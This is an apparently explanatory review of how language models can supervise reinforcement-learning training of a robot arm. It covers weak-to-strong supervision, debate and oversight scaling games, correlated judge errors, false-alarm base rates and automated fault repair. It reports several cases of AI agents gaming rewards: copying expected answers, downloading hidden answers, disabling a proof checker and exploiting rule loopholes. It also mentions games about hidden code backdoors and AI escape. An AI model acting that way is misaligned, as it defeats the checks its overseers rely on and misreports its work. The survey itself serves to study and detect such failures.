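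People are not very consistent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that an evaluator answers at random 10 per cent of the time. In most Atari games, human comparisons were about as useful as the same number of artificial ones, or as 40 per cent fewer. Possible reasons for the shortfall include mistakes, disagreements between evaluators and an uneven pace of work. Language models do not get tired, but they are not perfectly consistent either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two copies of the same judge, changing only the random seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean that they always erred on the same examples.

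If a badly trained robot injures someone, the language model that supervised its training cannot compensate the victim or lose its job, so the people who deployed the model remain responsible. But they may know much less about the training than if they had supervised it themselves. One solution is to let a model search the records and leave the final decision to a person. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to look for cheating in every run, then confirmed each flagged case by hand. This works only for problems that the model flags. If a supervisor rarely intervenes, people can review everything. One person could read the 171 Manager calls in Rao and Advani's experiments in a day or two.

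### When checking is easier than doing

Supervision is easier when the supervisor can recognise a good result without being able to produce one. OpenAI describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Mathematical proofs written in the Lean language are even easier to supervise, because a computer can check a proof that took a model days to find.

Checking is harder when the evidence doesn't show the quality being checked. For example, a supervisor can't determine torque from a video, however closely it watches. Plans are also hard to judge before anyone has tried them, and even experienced researchers often disagree about which proposal is better. Running an experiment may be the easiest way to judge it.

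Ruling out a fault is harder than finding one, because a robot arm that completes a hundred episodes safely may still collide in a later one. If a fault appears once in 1,000 episodes, a supervisor that inspects 200 random episodes has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. A language model can inspect more episodes than a person, but that helps only if the model would recognise the fault and the test situations can trigger it.

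### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Even a supervisor that makes many mistakes can sometimes train a more capable learner. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with language models as an analogy for people supervising superhuman AI. They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is

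$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

where each $P$ is a score on the task. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes did no harm.

The results depended strongly on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent. This last result matters most for scalable oversight because reward models work by predicting human preferences.

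Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell as further training fitted it more closely to the faulty labels. Burns and colleagues reduced this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the largest difference in size, but the method did not work in every setting.

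Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can surpass its supervisor because it already has the relevant knowledge from its initial training on text, and the supervisor's labels only show it which task to perform. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, add that the supervisor can also contribute knowledge the student lacks. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, supervisors averaged 79.2 per cent accuracy, their students 82.5 and students trained on correct labels 86.3. On these averages, the supervisors' students recovered 3.3 of the 7.1 points between the supervisors and the students trained on correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 46 per cent. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the supervisor's student was right 42.2 per cent of the time, using knowledge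 that must have come from the supervisor.

Student models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor.

By 2026, language models had begun doing such research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for better ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. A newer study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in other language models. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the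 target model for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to improve its safety scores.

The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a safety benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the agents. The agents supervised another model's training impressively, but they relied on public benchmarks to measure whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success is measurable, and they contrast them with problems where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass.

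The weak-to-strong results do not transfer directly to the robot arm. Its network starts with random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge for the supervisor to bring out, and rewarding its confidence would only reinforce its first guesses. Anything it learns beyond the supervisor's advice must come from the environment. Experience can correct bad advice if part of the reward comes from a reliable check that the arm succeeded safely, but the arm has no comparable source of correction if all of the reward comes from the language model.

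### Tests of debate and critique

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the difference in capability between two language models. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. For an overseer with rating $E_G$ and an opponent with rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

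Each model has a general rating, from a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for each role in each game. When two models' general ratings differ by 400 points, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating general ratings to game ratings, then used them to estimate how often an overseer would succeed at that gap.

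| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

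The estimates already include the benefit of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game.

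At this gap, debate comes out far ahead only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and the debate adds almost nothing to guessing. The trend is more encouraging, because on three of the four sets of questions more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. The debaters always argued against each other, as instructed, so the experiment does not cover debaters that cooperate to deceive the judge.

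Backdoor Code tests critique, since the overseer reads a program and looks for something wrong with it. More capable opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Even the strongest opponents won only about half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the estimate of 10 per cent must rely heavily on extending the fitted lines and is weak evidence that critique would fail that badly. Critique has worked in practice, though against honest mistakes. In Hogan and colleagues' research system, one model found leaked data in an evaluation that another had built.

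Two language models could debate the behavior of a robot arm's controller, even though the controller cannot take part. If the arm collides with obstacles less often, one model might argue that it has learned to avoid them and the other that it has almost stopped moving. A judge could then ask for the average distance the arm travelled. Debate could help when the models disagree about data they all have, but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody took, and it is less useful if both debaters and the judge share the same wrong assumption.

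### Why another model's opinion may add little

Goel and colleagues measure how far two models make the same mistakes. They start from an earlier measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate would both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, $k$ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The models are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent.

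This measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues' own measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), has the same form but defines observed agreement as

$$c_{\text{obs}}^{p} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $D$ is the set of multiple-choice questions, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ for question $x$. The inner sum is the chance that both would pick the same option if each chose according to its probabilities. They adjust the chance term to match. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree only as often as independent models with their accuracy would, and a higher value means that their mistakes are more alike.

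When nine language models marked the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this is fair, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 per cent. The likely reason is that a judge with the same misconception as the model it is marking accepts the wrong answer as correct.

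Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, but did not establish why.

Asking several models and taking a vote therefore helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth, given the average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors:

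$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Five small open models, each given two prompts, served as ten judges. The average correlation between them was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4 independent judges. These three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

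The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07. Mixing them did not always improve the vote, because weak judges can outvote a strong judge that is right, even when their errors differ from its own. On general questions, the three leading models were right 93.3 per cent of the time and a mixed group of eleven 91.5 per cent. On a safety dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group scored 71.3 per cent and the leading models 68.0 per cent.

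*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures overstate how much the models share misconceptions, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters that answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without any shared misconception. The study suggests overlapping training texts, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, all of which are plausible for language models in general.

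Different kinds of systems do not necessarily make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at marking work against written criteria, and found that their errors were correlated. Some of these errors may come from the human marking, for instance if the markers followed unwritten conventions. Judges that read only the criteria would then all make the same error, whatever their design.

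### A language model and a small control network

Almost none of the suggested causes of similar errors apply to the robot arm's network, which learned entirely by moving a simulated arm, without text or feedback from people. A language model might misread an instruction or repeat a common misconception, but there would be no reason for the network to make the same error by itself. In this respect, a language model may be a more independent supervisor for a small controller than for another language model.

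Training can remove this independence if the language model also supplies the reward, because the arm then learns behavior that reflects the model's misunderstandings, such as hovering near the target instead of reaching it. The supervisor and the learner can also depend on the same faulty data. If the simulator underreports an obstacle's size, the arm will pass too close and the telemetry will record a safe distance.

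A language model may also find the arm harder to understand because the two work differently. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that systems with similar internal workings make similar mistakes. If so, a language model has an advantage in anticipating another language model's errors. It can attempt the same question, see where it tends to go wrong, and draw on a large literature about such failures. It has no comparable way to put itself in the position of the arm's network, which turns 14 numbers into two joint velocities.

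A language model supervising a robot arm may explain the arm's behaviour in human terms. If the arm slows down near large obstacles, the model may call this caution and expect the arm to be careful near small obstacles in awkward places too. But the network controlling the arm may simply have learned to output lower velocities when the input for the obstacle's radius is high. Both explanations fit the episodes with large obstacles, though only the second predicts a collision with a small obstacle.

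CAPA is designed for multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues applied it only to language models, so their results do not show how large this effect is for controllers. An easy and direct test would be to have the supervising model mark, before each evaluation, which of 100 new scenes it expects the arm to fail. If its predictions were no better than those of a simple rule, such as expecting failure wherever the obstacle lies between the tip and the target, there would be little reason to trust its explanations of the arm's behaviour.

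## Which failures the supervising model can detect

A supervising model can detect a failure only if the failure changes something in the data the model receives. Telemetry is enough to detect many ordinary training problems. When training diverges, the updates are too large and the loss swings or grows instead of settling. Overfitting shows in results on unseen data. When exploration collapses, the learner's actions become less varied, so their entropy, a measure of that variety, falls. Stalled progress shows as a flat success rate. Plotted curves can help because, as Fang and colleagues point out, a text summary may miss the point where a run starts to diverge or level off.

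Other failures are visible only in single episodes. If a robot arm circles its target until time runs out, the telemetry records only a failed episode, but a record of the arm's path shows the loop. Episodes can also reveal that a learner has exploited a fault in the simulator. If the simulator checks for collisions only at the end of each time step, a fast arm could pass through a small obstacle between two checks, and the telemetry would record a safe success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, distinguishes such cases, in which a learner breaks a constraint of its environment, from those in which it games its reward. The distinction affects the remedy, because new reward weights would not stop the arm from passing through obstacles.

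When a learner hacks its reward, the telemetry and most episodes can still look normal. To detect the hacking, a supervising model has to compare the score with a separate measure of what people wanted.

Some failures do not appear in the collected data. The failure may be too rare to have occurred yet, no sensor may record it, or a wrong goal may have led to the same actions as the right one throughout training. More data of the same kind rarely helps. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is very inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It recommends adversarial testing, which means searching for situations where the learner is likely to fail. The developers of the language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) similarly had a "hack agent" look for ways to cheat in their training environments, fixed the ones it found, and repeated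 this until it found no more. The agent discovered many exploits that they had never observed during training.

| Failure | Evidence needed | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Loss and size of updates over time | Earlier checkpoint, lower learning rate |
| Overfitting | Results on unseen data | Early stopping, more data |
| Collapse of exploration | Variety of actions over time | Earlier checkpoint, stronger exploration |
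| Stalled progress | Success at each stage of the task | Depends on the cause |
| Collisions | Contacts in single episodes | Higher penalty, more practice near obstacles |
| Loops | Path taken in single episodes | Reward that pays nothing for repetition |
| Exploited simulator fault | Full record of positions and forces | Repair of the simulator, then retraining |
| Reward hacking | Score and an independent measure of the outcome | Corrected reward, then retraining |
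| Rare failure | Deliberate search for difficult situations | Training on the situations found |
| Wrong goal that fits the training data | Situations in which the two goals require different actions | More varied training situations |

### Detection, diagnosis and repair in one system

Finding faults in telemetry does not require a language model. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, 2024) describes a tool that checks training records against known properties of reinforcement learning, issues warnings and suggests possible solutions. In a test with 15 developers and experts, it identified 3.6 times as many defects as manual debugging.

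Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, automate the whole process from alarm to repair. Their learners are language models that practise arithmetic-style problems through reinforcement learning. To create test cases, they deliberately introduced 16 types of fault into training runs, in five families:

- **Reward:** inflated rewards, collapsed rewards and reward hacking.
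- **Generation:** empty, repetitive, very short or very long answers.
- **Optimisation:** excessive drift from the starting model, updates that almost vanish, and collapse of exploration.
- **Credit assignment:** errors in working out which actions led to a reward.
- **Tools and environment:** failed tool calls, corrupted observations and episodes that end at the wrong time.

The benchmark contains 320 runs with obvious faults, 448 with subtle ones and 11 healthy runs. A program discarded any run in which the intended fault did not show in the telemetry, so the benchmark cannot measure how often faults leave no trace.

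Their system, RFT-FM, works in four steps:

1. **Detection.** A statistical program compares a run's reward, entropy and other signals with those of healthy runs. It combines the deviations into a severity score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.
2. **Attribution.** A classifier uses the way the signals develop over 20 training steps to name the most likely fault.
3. **Repair.** A language model, Qwen-Plus, receives the diagnosis and the current settings and changes some of the settings.
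4. **Rechecking.** The system trains again with the new settings and recalculates the severity score.

The program detected 78.8 per cent of the obvious faults and 58.7 per cent of the subtle ones. More than 99 per cent of its alarms were correct, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because almost all of the runs were faulty. The figures correspond to one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, or 9 per cent, and with so few runs the true rate could be below 1 per cent or as high as 40. Zhang and colleagues combine the detection rate and the share of alarms that were correct into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 88.0 per cent for obvious faults and 73.9 for subtle ones. A program that raised an alarm for every run would have scored 98 per cent or more.

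Averaged over the five families, RFT-FM scored 80.7 per cent on obvious faults, and TranAD, a general neural network for finding anomalies in time series, scored 86.6. On subtle faults RFT-FM was slightly ahead, by 70.8 to 68.9. Isolation Forest, an older method that looks at summary statistics, fell from 68.6 per cent on obvious faults to 7.2 on subtle ones. Without healthy runs as a reference, RFT-FM's hit rate on obvious faults dropped to 11.9 per cent. This could be a problem for a supervisor of a new kind of learner, for which no healthy runs exist yet.

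Identifying the type of fault was harder than detecting that there was one. The average F1 score across the 16 fault types was 85.5 per cent for obvious faults but 42.2 per cent for subtle ones. A simple classifier that looks up the most similar known runs did almost as well as RFT-FM on obvious faults but clearly worse on subtle ones.

The repairs were not reliable. The severity score fell in 46.25 per cent of cases, which is consistent with 37 successes in 80 attempts, and the median case got 5.8 per cent worse. Repairs worked best for faults in tools and the environment, where 73 per cent of cases improved. For reward faults, only 40 per cent improved and the median case got 63 per cent worse. An improvement here means only that the severity score fell, and Zhang and colleagues do not show that the repaired learners solved more problems.

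### When success and failure rise together

A policy's success rate can rise while it hacks its reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from images of an attempt whether the robot has carried out its instruction. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, to 27 per cent, but it also raised wrong-drawer openings from 14 to 25 per cent of attempts. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed. The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, where training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer openings from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

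Testing Robometer beforehand in the usual way would not have revealed the problem. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time. This probability is the AUROC, a common measure of detectors, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Against wrong-drawer attempts alone, the AUROC was only 53.9 per cent. Those attempts made up about a sixth of all failures, and most of the others were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved very little.

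Luo and colleagues also explain why the wrong behaviour grows. Suppose training maximises the reward $r$ but charges the policy for moving away from its starting point, with $\beta$ as the size of the charge. As $\beta$ comes down from a very high value, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

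An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so both became more common, while the other, low-scoring attempts became less common.

This gives a supervising model a check it can make before training. It has the untrained policy make 120 to 512 attempts (one training run takes 5,040), sorts them by outcome and compares the average rewards. In tasks where a wrong action mainly replaces a correct one, it compares the wrong attempts with the successes instead. In all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, the check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase, and in seven they made the prediction before training. However, the check works only if someone has thought to treat the wrong drawer as a separate category and can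 label it.

### How well language models recognise reward hacking

Most measurements of how well language models detect failures involve coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Researchers usually report a hit rate (the share of hacks caught) and a false-alarm rate (the share of honest attempts wrongly flagged). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) explains that a missed hack is a direct risk and that too many false alarms overwhelm the people who check them.

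*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read or edit them. Some agents copied the expected answers into their programs instead of solving the problem. The researchers counted 12 hacks among 308 solutions from two agents. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, missed 2 of the hacks and wrongly flagged 2 other solutions. All four errors were on problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where even people can disagree about what counts as cheating. The judge did well, but 12 hacks is a small sample. People also mainly reviewed solutions that at least one automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably not appear in the count.

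Gabor and colleagues also tried hidden tests, which a program with copied answers should fail. These tests added little to what the judge detected. Some legitimate programs failed a hidden test because of an overlooked special case, and three of Claude Code's solutions passed all of them with shortcuts that did not solve the general problem.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) made harder cases for their benchmark, TRACE. They asked Claude Code to write realistic conversations in which an agent cheats in one of 54 subtle ways, along with honest ones that look suspicious. Three software engineers checked the conversations and accepted about 81 per cent, leaving 268 with cheating and 249 without.

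The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it judged each conversation alone and 63 per cent when it saw several together. The paper calls these figures detection rates, but they are averages of the F1 scores for hacked and honest conversations, not the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points with groups of ten. When it judged conversations one at a time, it never raised a false alarm but missed most of the hacks. Most of the benefit came from moving from one conversation to five, and comparison worked better when most of the group was honest. Comparison is therefore promising for detecting a new hack, but it may fail once the hack has spread to most episodes.

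The models often missed a hack because the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described what it was doing. They also tended to treat cheating as merely poor engineering. The three best models agreed on 90.9 per cent of the conversations, so another model would often make the same mistake.

A larger comparison, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), tested six language models on 5,021 cases from six public datasets, including TRACE. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini was right in 93.4 per cent of cases, so if half of the cases were hacks, it caught about 89 per cent of them. On TRACE and another dataset of long sessions with tools, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points.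 Session length may not fully explain these drops, because the two datasets also contain different tasks and kinds of hack.

The evidence a detector has can matter more than which model it uses. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to find which records in a dataset belonged together. The agent instead downloaded the hidden answers, submitted them in the required format, and got the same score as an agent that had done the work. A detector that read only the transcripts of such sessions was 36 per cent accurate, while a system with records of file access, permissions and scoring was 96 per cent accurate.

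These rates don't apply directly to a small control network. A coding agent's actions are already text, and it often explains them, whereas the robot arm produces two joint velocities. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a small detector's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621 without the agent's written reasoning. A strong language model may depend on the reasoning much less. In Quan and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.5 Flash fell only from 0.977 to 0.950 without it, but the model could still read the commands and code. Training a detector on one kind of data also may not help with another. After Quan and colleagues trained a small model until it was nearly perfect on free-form cases, it did worse than before on multiple-choice ones.

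Comparing episodes probably also works for a robot arm, and is easier there because the arm can repeat exactly the same scene under different policies. Complete records should help too, because a simulator can store every position and force. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), vision-language models judging images got much better at telling failed robot attempts from successful ones after training on examples of both.

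### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of faulty episodes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones. Among 100,000 episodes, it catches 90 of the 100 faulty ones and raises 1,998 false alarms. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms, or about 4 per cent, are real. In general, if a share $p$ of episodes is faulty, and the monitor has hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

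$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

In one training run of the robot arm, with 8,333 episodes, the supervisor would raise 7 or 8 real alarms and about 166 false ones. If it changed the reward after every alarm, it would nearly always be disrupting training that was going well.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that because intrusions are rare, the false-alarm rate limits computer intrusion detection systems more than the hit rate does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how rarity affects detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80 per cent of attacks and 2 per cent of sessions were under attack, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every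 real one. If only 0.1 per cent of sessions were under attack, 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be real.

A second monitor can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The table assumes the second monitor has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first, except in the last row, where it repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 good episodes | Share of alarms that are real |
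|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Two independent monitors agree | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Either of two independent monitors | 99 | 3,956 | 2% |
| Two monitors agree, with shared errors | 81 | 999 | 8% |

If the monitors must agree before flagging a fault, they miss 9 of the 90 faults that one monitor would have caught. Requiring agreement removes nearly all false alarms if the monitors' errors are independent, but only half if they share errors as in the last row.

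Two language models tend to make the same mistakes, so one is unlikely to be an independent check on the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this is especially true of models from the same developer. A better second check for the robot arm would use different evidence, such as contact forces measured by replaying the flagged episode in another simulator.

A monitor's alarms also become more reliable as a hack spreads. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a hack that starts in 1 episode in 1,000 may soon appear in 1 in 20. The same monitor would then flag about 64 episodes in every 1,000 instead of 21, and 70 per cent of those alarms would be real. Even when single alarms are too unreliable to act on, a supervising model can treat a sudden increase in their number as a warning.

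### From an alarm to its cause

An alarm shows that something is wrong but does not identify the fault. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that similar changes in reward or entropy can have different causes, and that a fault in one component may be visible only through its effects on another. According to *SimHack* (2026), review and repair can remain a bottleneck even when the diagnosis is correct.

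One way to find the cause of a failure is to test competing explanations that predict different results. *FARL* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this for learners that control simulated robots and play simple games. Suppose a robot hand touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. The reward may increase when the hand approaches the object but not when it holds it, or the learner's inputs may make it hard to tell where the target is. Correcting the reward should make the hand hold the object longer if the reward is at fault, while better inputs should lead to more movement towards the target if the inputs are at fault. The system can change one component, keep the others fixed and check which prediction comes true.

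In one such comparison, the learner had to pick up a key, open a door and leave a room. Completion rose from 20 to 100 per cent when the system changed only the learning algorithm and its settings, keeping the same reward, inputs and exploration method. Attributing the earlier failures to the reward would have led the supervisor to replace a component that worked. Early results can also mislead the supervisor. One design for this task reached 79.9 per cent completion early in training and later fell to 5.2, while another started at 8.0 and reached 99.5.

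On a task in which a simulated hand moves an object, the best design from Jin and colleagues' system succeeded in 97.1 per cent of attempts, while Eureka, which searches only for rewards, had a success rate of zero. Its search used almost four times as many training steps as Eureka's, so better diagnosis may not explain the whole difference.

A repair can also remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose a software error gives the robot arm too small a value for the obstacle's radius. The arm collides often, so the supervising model raises the collision penalty, and the arm learns to keep further away from everything. Collisions fall, so the repair would look successful if judged by the collision rate. But the radius is still wrong, and the arm may now avoid targets it could reach safely. RFT-FM's repairs have the same weakness, because the language model changes training settings even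 when the fault lies in the observations or the reward calculation.

Blocking a specific exploit often fails for this reason. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to prove a theorem in Lean switched off part of the proof checker and submitted an invalid proof. Forbidding that one setting would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the agent's files can change how the checker works. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score highly under 72 simulated sets of rules, such as financial regulations, and added a new rule whenever a model found a loophole. The new rules often closed only the particular version found, and the models moved on to subtler ones. Heavier penalties slowed the search for loopholes but did not stop it.

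A remedy can suppress hacking by destroying the ability people wanted. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several remedies on a language model that could either solve arithmetic puzzles or tamper with the tests. All reduced hacking to below 20 per cent of attempts, but one also reduced the share of puzzles the model actually solved to zero. Penalising detected hacks preserved the model's ability, as did removing examples of cheating from its earlier training data. A supervisor needs the true success rate as well as the hacking rate to tell these outcomes apart.

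Luo and colleagues first tried simple repairs for the wrong-drawer problem. Training less strongly only slowed the problem's growth. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved also failed, because the arm often nudged other drawers while opening the right one. The cause was that Robometer rewarded movement of the wrong drawer. They therefore returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator after each attempt, and had Robometer score new images of the result. Success rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer openings stayed about as rare as with the simulator's own reward.

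## Why behaviour does not reveal the learner's objective

A supervising model observes what a learner does in a sample of situations and must infer what the learner would pursue in all the others. This inference can fail even if the sample is huge, the records are perfect and the learner has never made a mistake, because several goals may call for the same actions in every sampled situation.

### The coin and the wall

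In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin always lies next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether the learner has learned to reach the coin or to reach the wall. Bayes' rule gives the odds after it has seen a record $D$ of training levels:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{wall}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{wall})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{wall})}$$

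The first fraction on the right compares how well the two explanations predict the record. In these levels, a learner that gets to the coin also gets to the wall, so every policy earns the same return under both goals. Both explanations therefore predict the record equally well, so the fraction is 1. A supervisor that starts with even odds still has even odds however many of these levels it observes.

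Suppose that 1 level in 1,000 has its coin somewhere else. The chance that 1,000 random levels include no such case is $0.999^{1000}$, or 0.37, and it takes about 3,000 levels to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Even if the sample includes such a level, the supervisor may not detect the problem, because a learner that always runs to the wall would still collect the coin in about 99.9 per cent of levels. A supervisor that can place the coin itself needs only a handful of levels, provided it identifies the coin's position as something to vary.

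### Many rewards explain one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. Researchers developed it mainly to learn what people want by watching them, for example while they drive, but the mathematics applies equally to a supervisor that watches a trained network. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a policy that takes action $a_1$ in every state, the condition is

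$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ contains the probabilities with which action $a$ leads from one state to another, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the expected discounted reward the policy collects from each state onward. The policy is therefore optimal if, in every state, its action leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

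A corridor of three cells shows how little this rules out. The learner can step left or right, a step into an end wall leaves it where it is, and it always steps right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition comes down to

$$R_{\text{middle}} \leq R_{\text{right}}, \qquad R_{\text{left}} \leq 0.1\,R_{\text{middle}} + 0.9\,R_{\text{right}}$$

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the left, middle and right cells satisfy both inequalities. So do rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and of 0.8, 0 and 1. Zero reward everywhere also satisfies them, since every policy is then optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. If somebody blocks the right-hand cell, a learner with rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 settles in the middle, while one with 0.8, 0 and 1 goes left.

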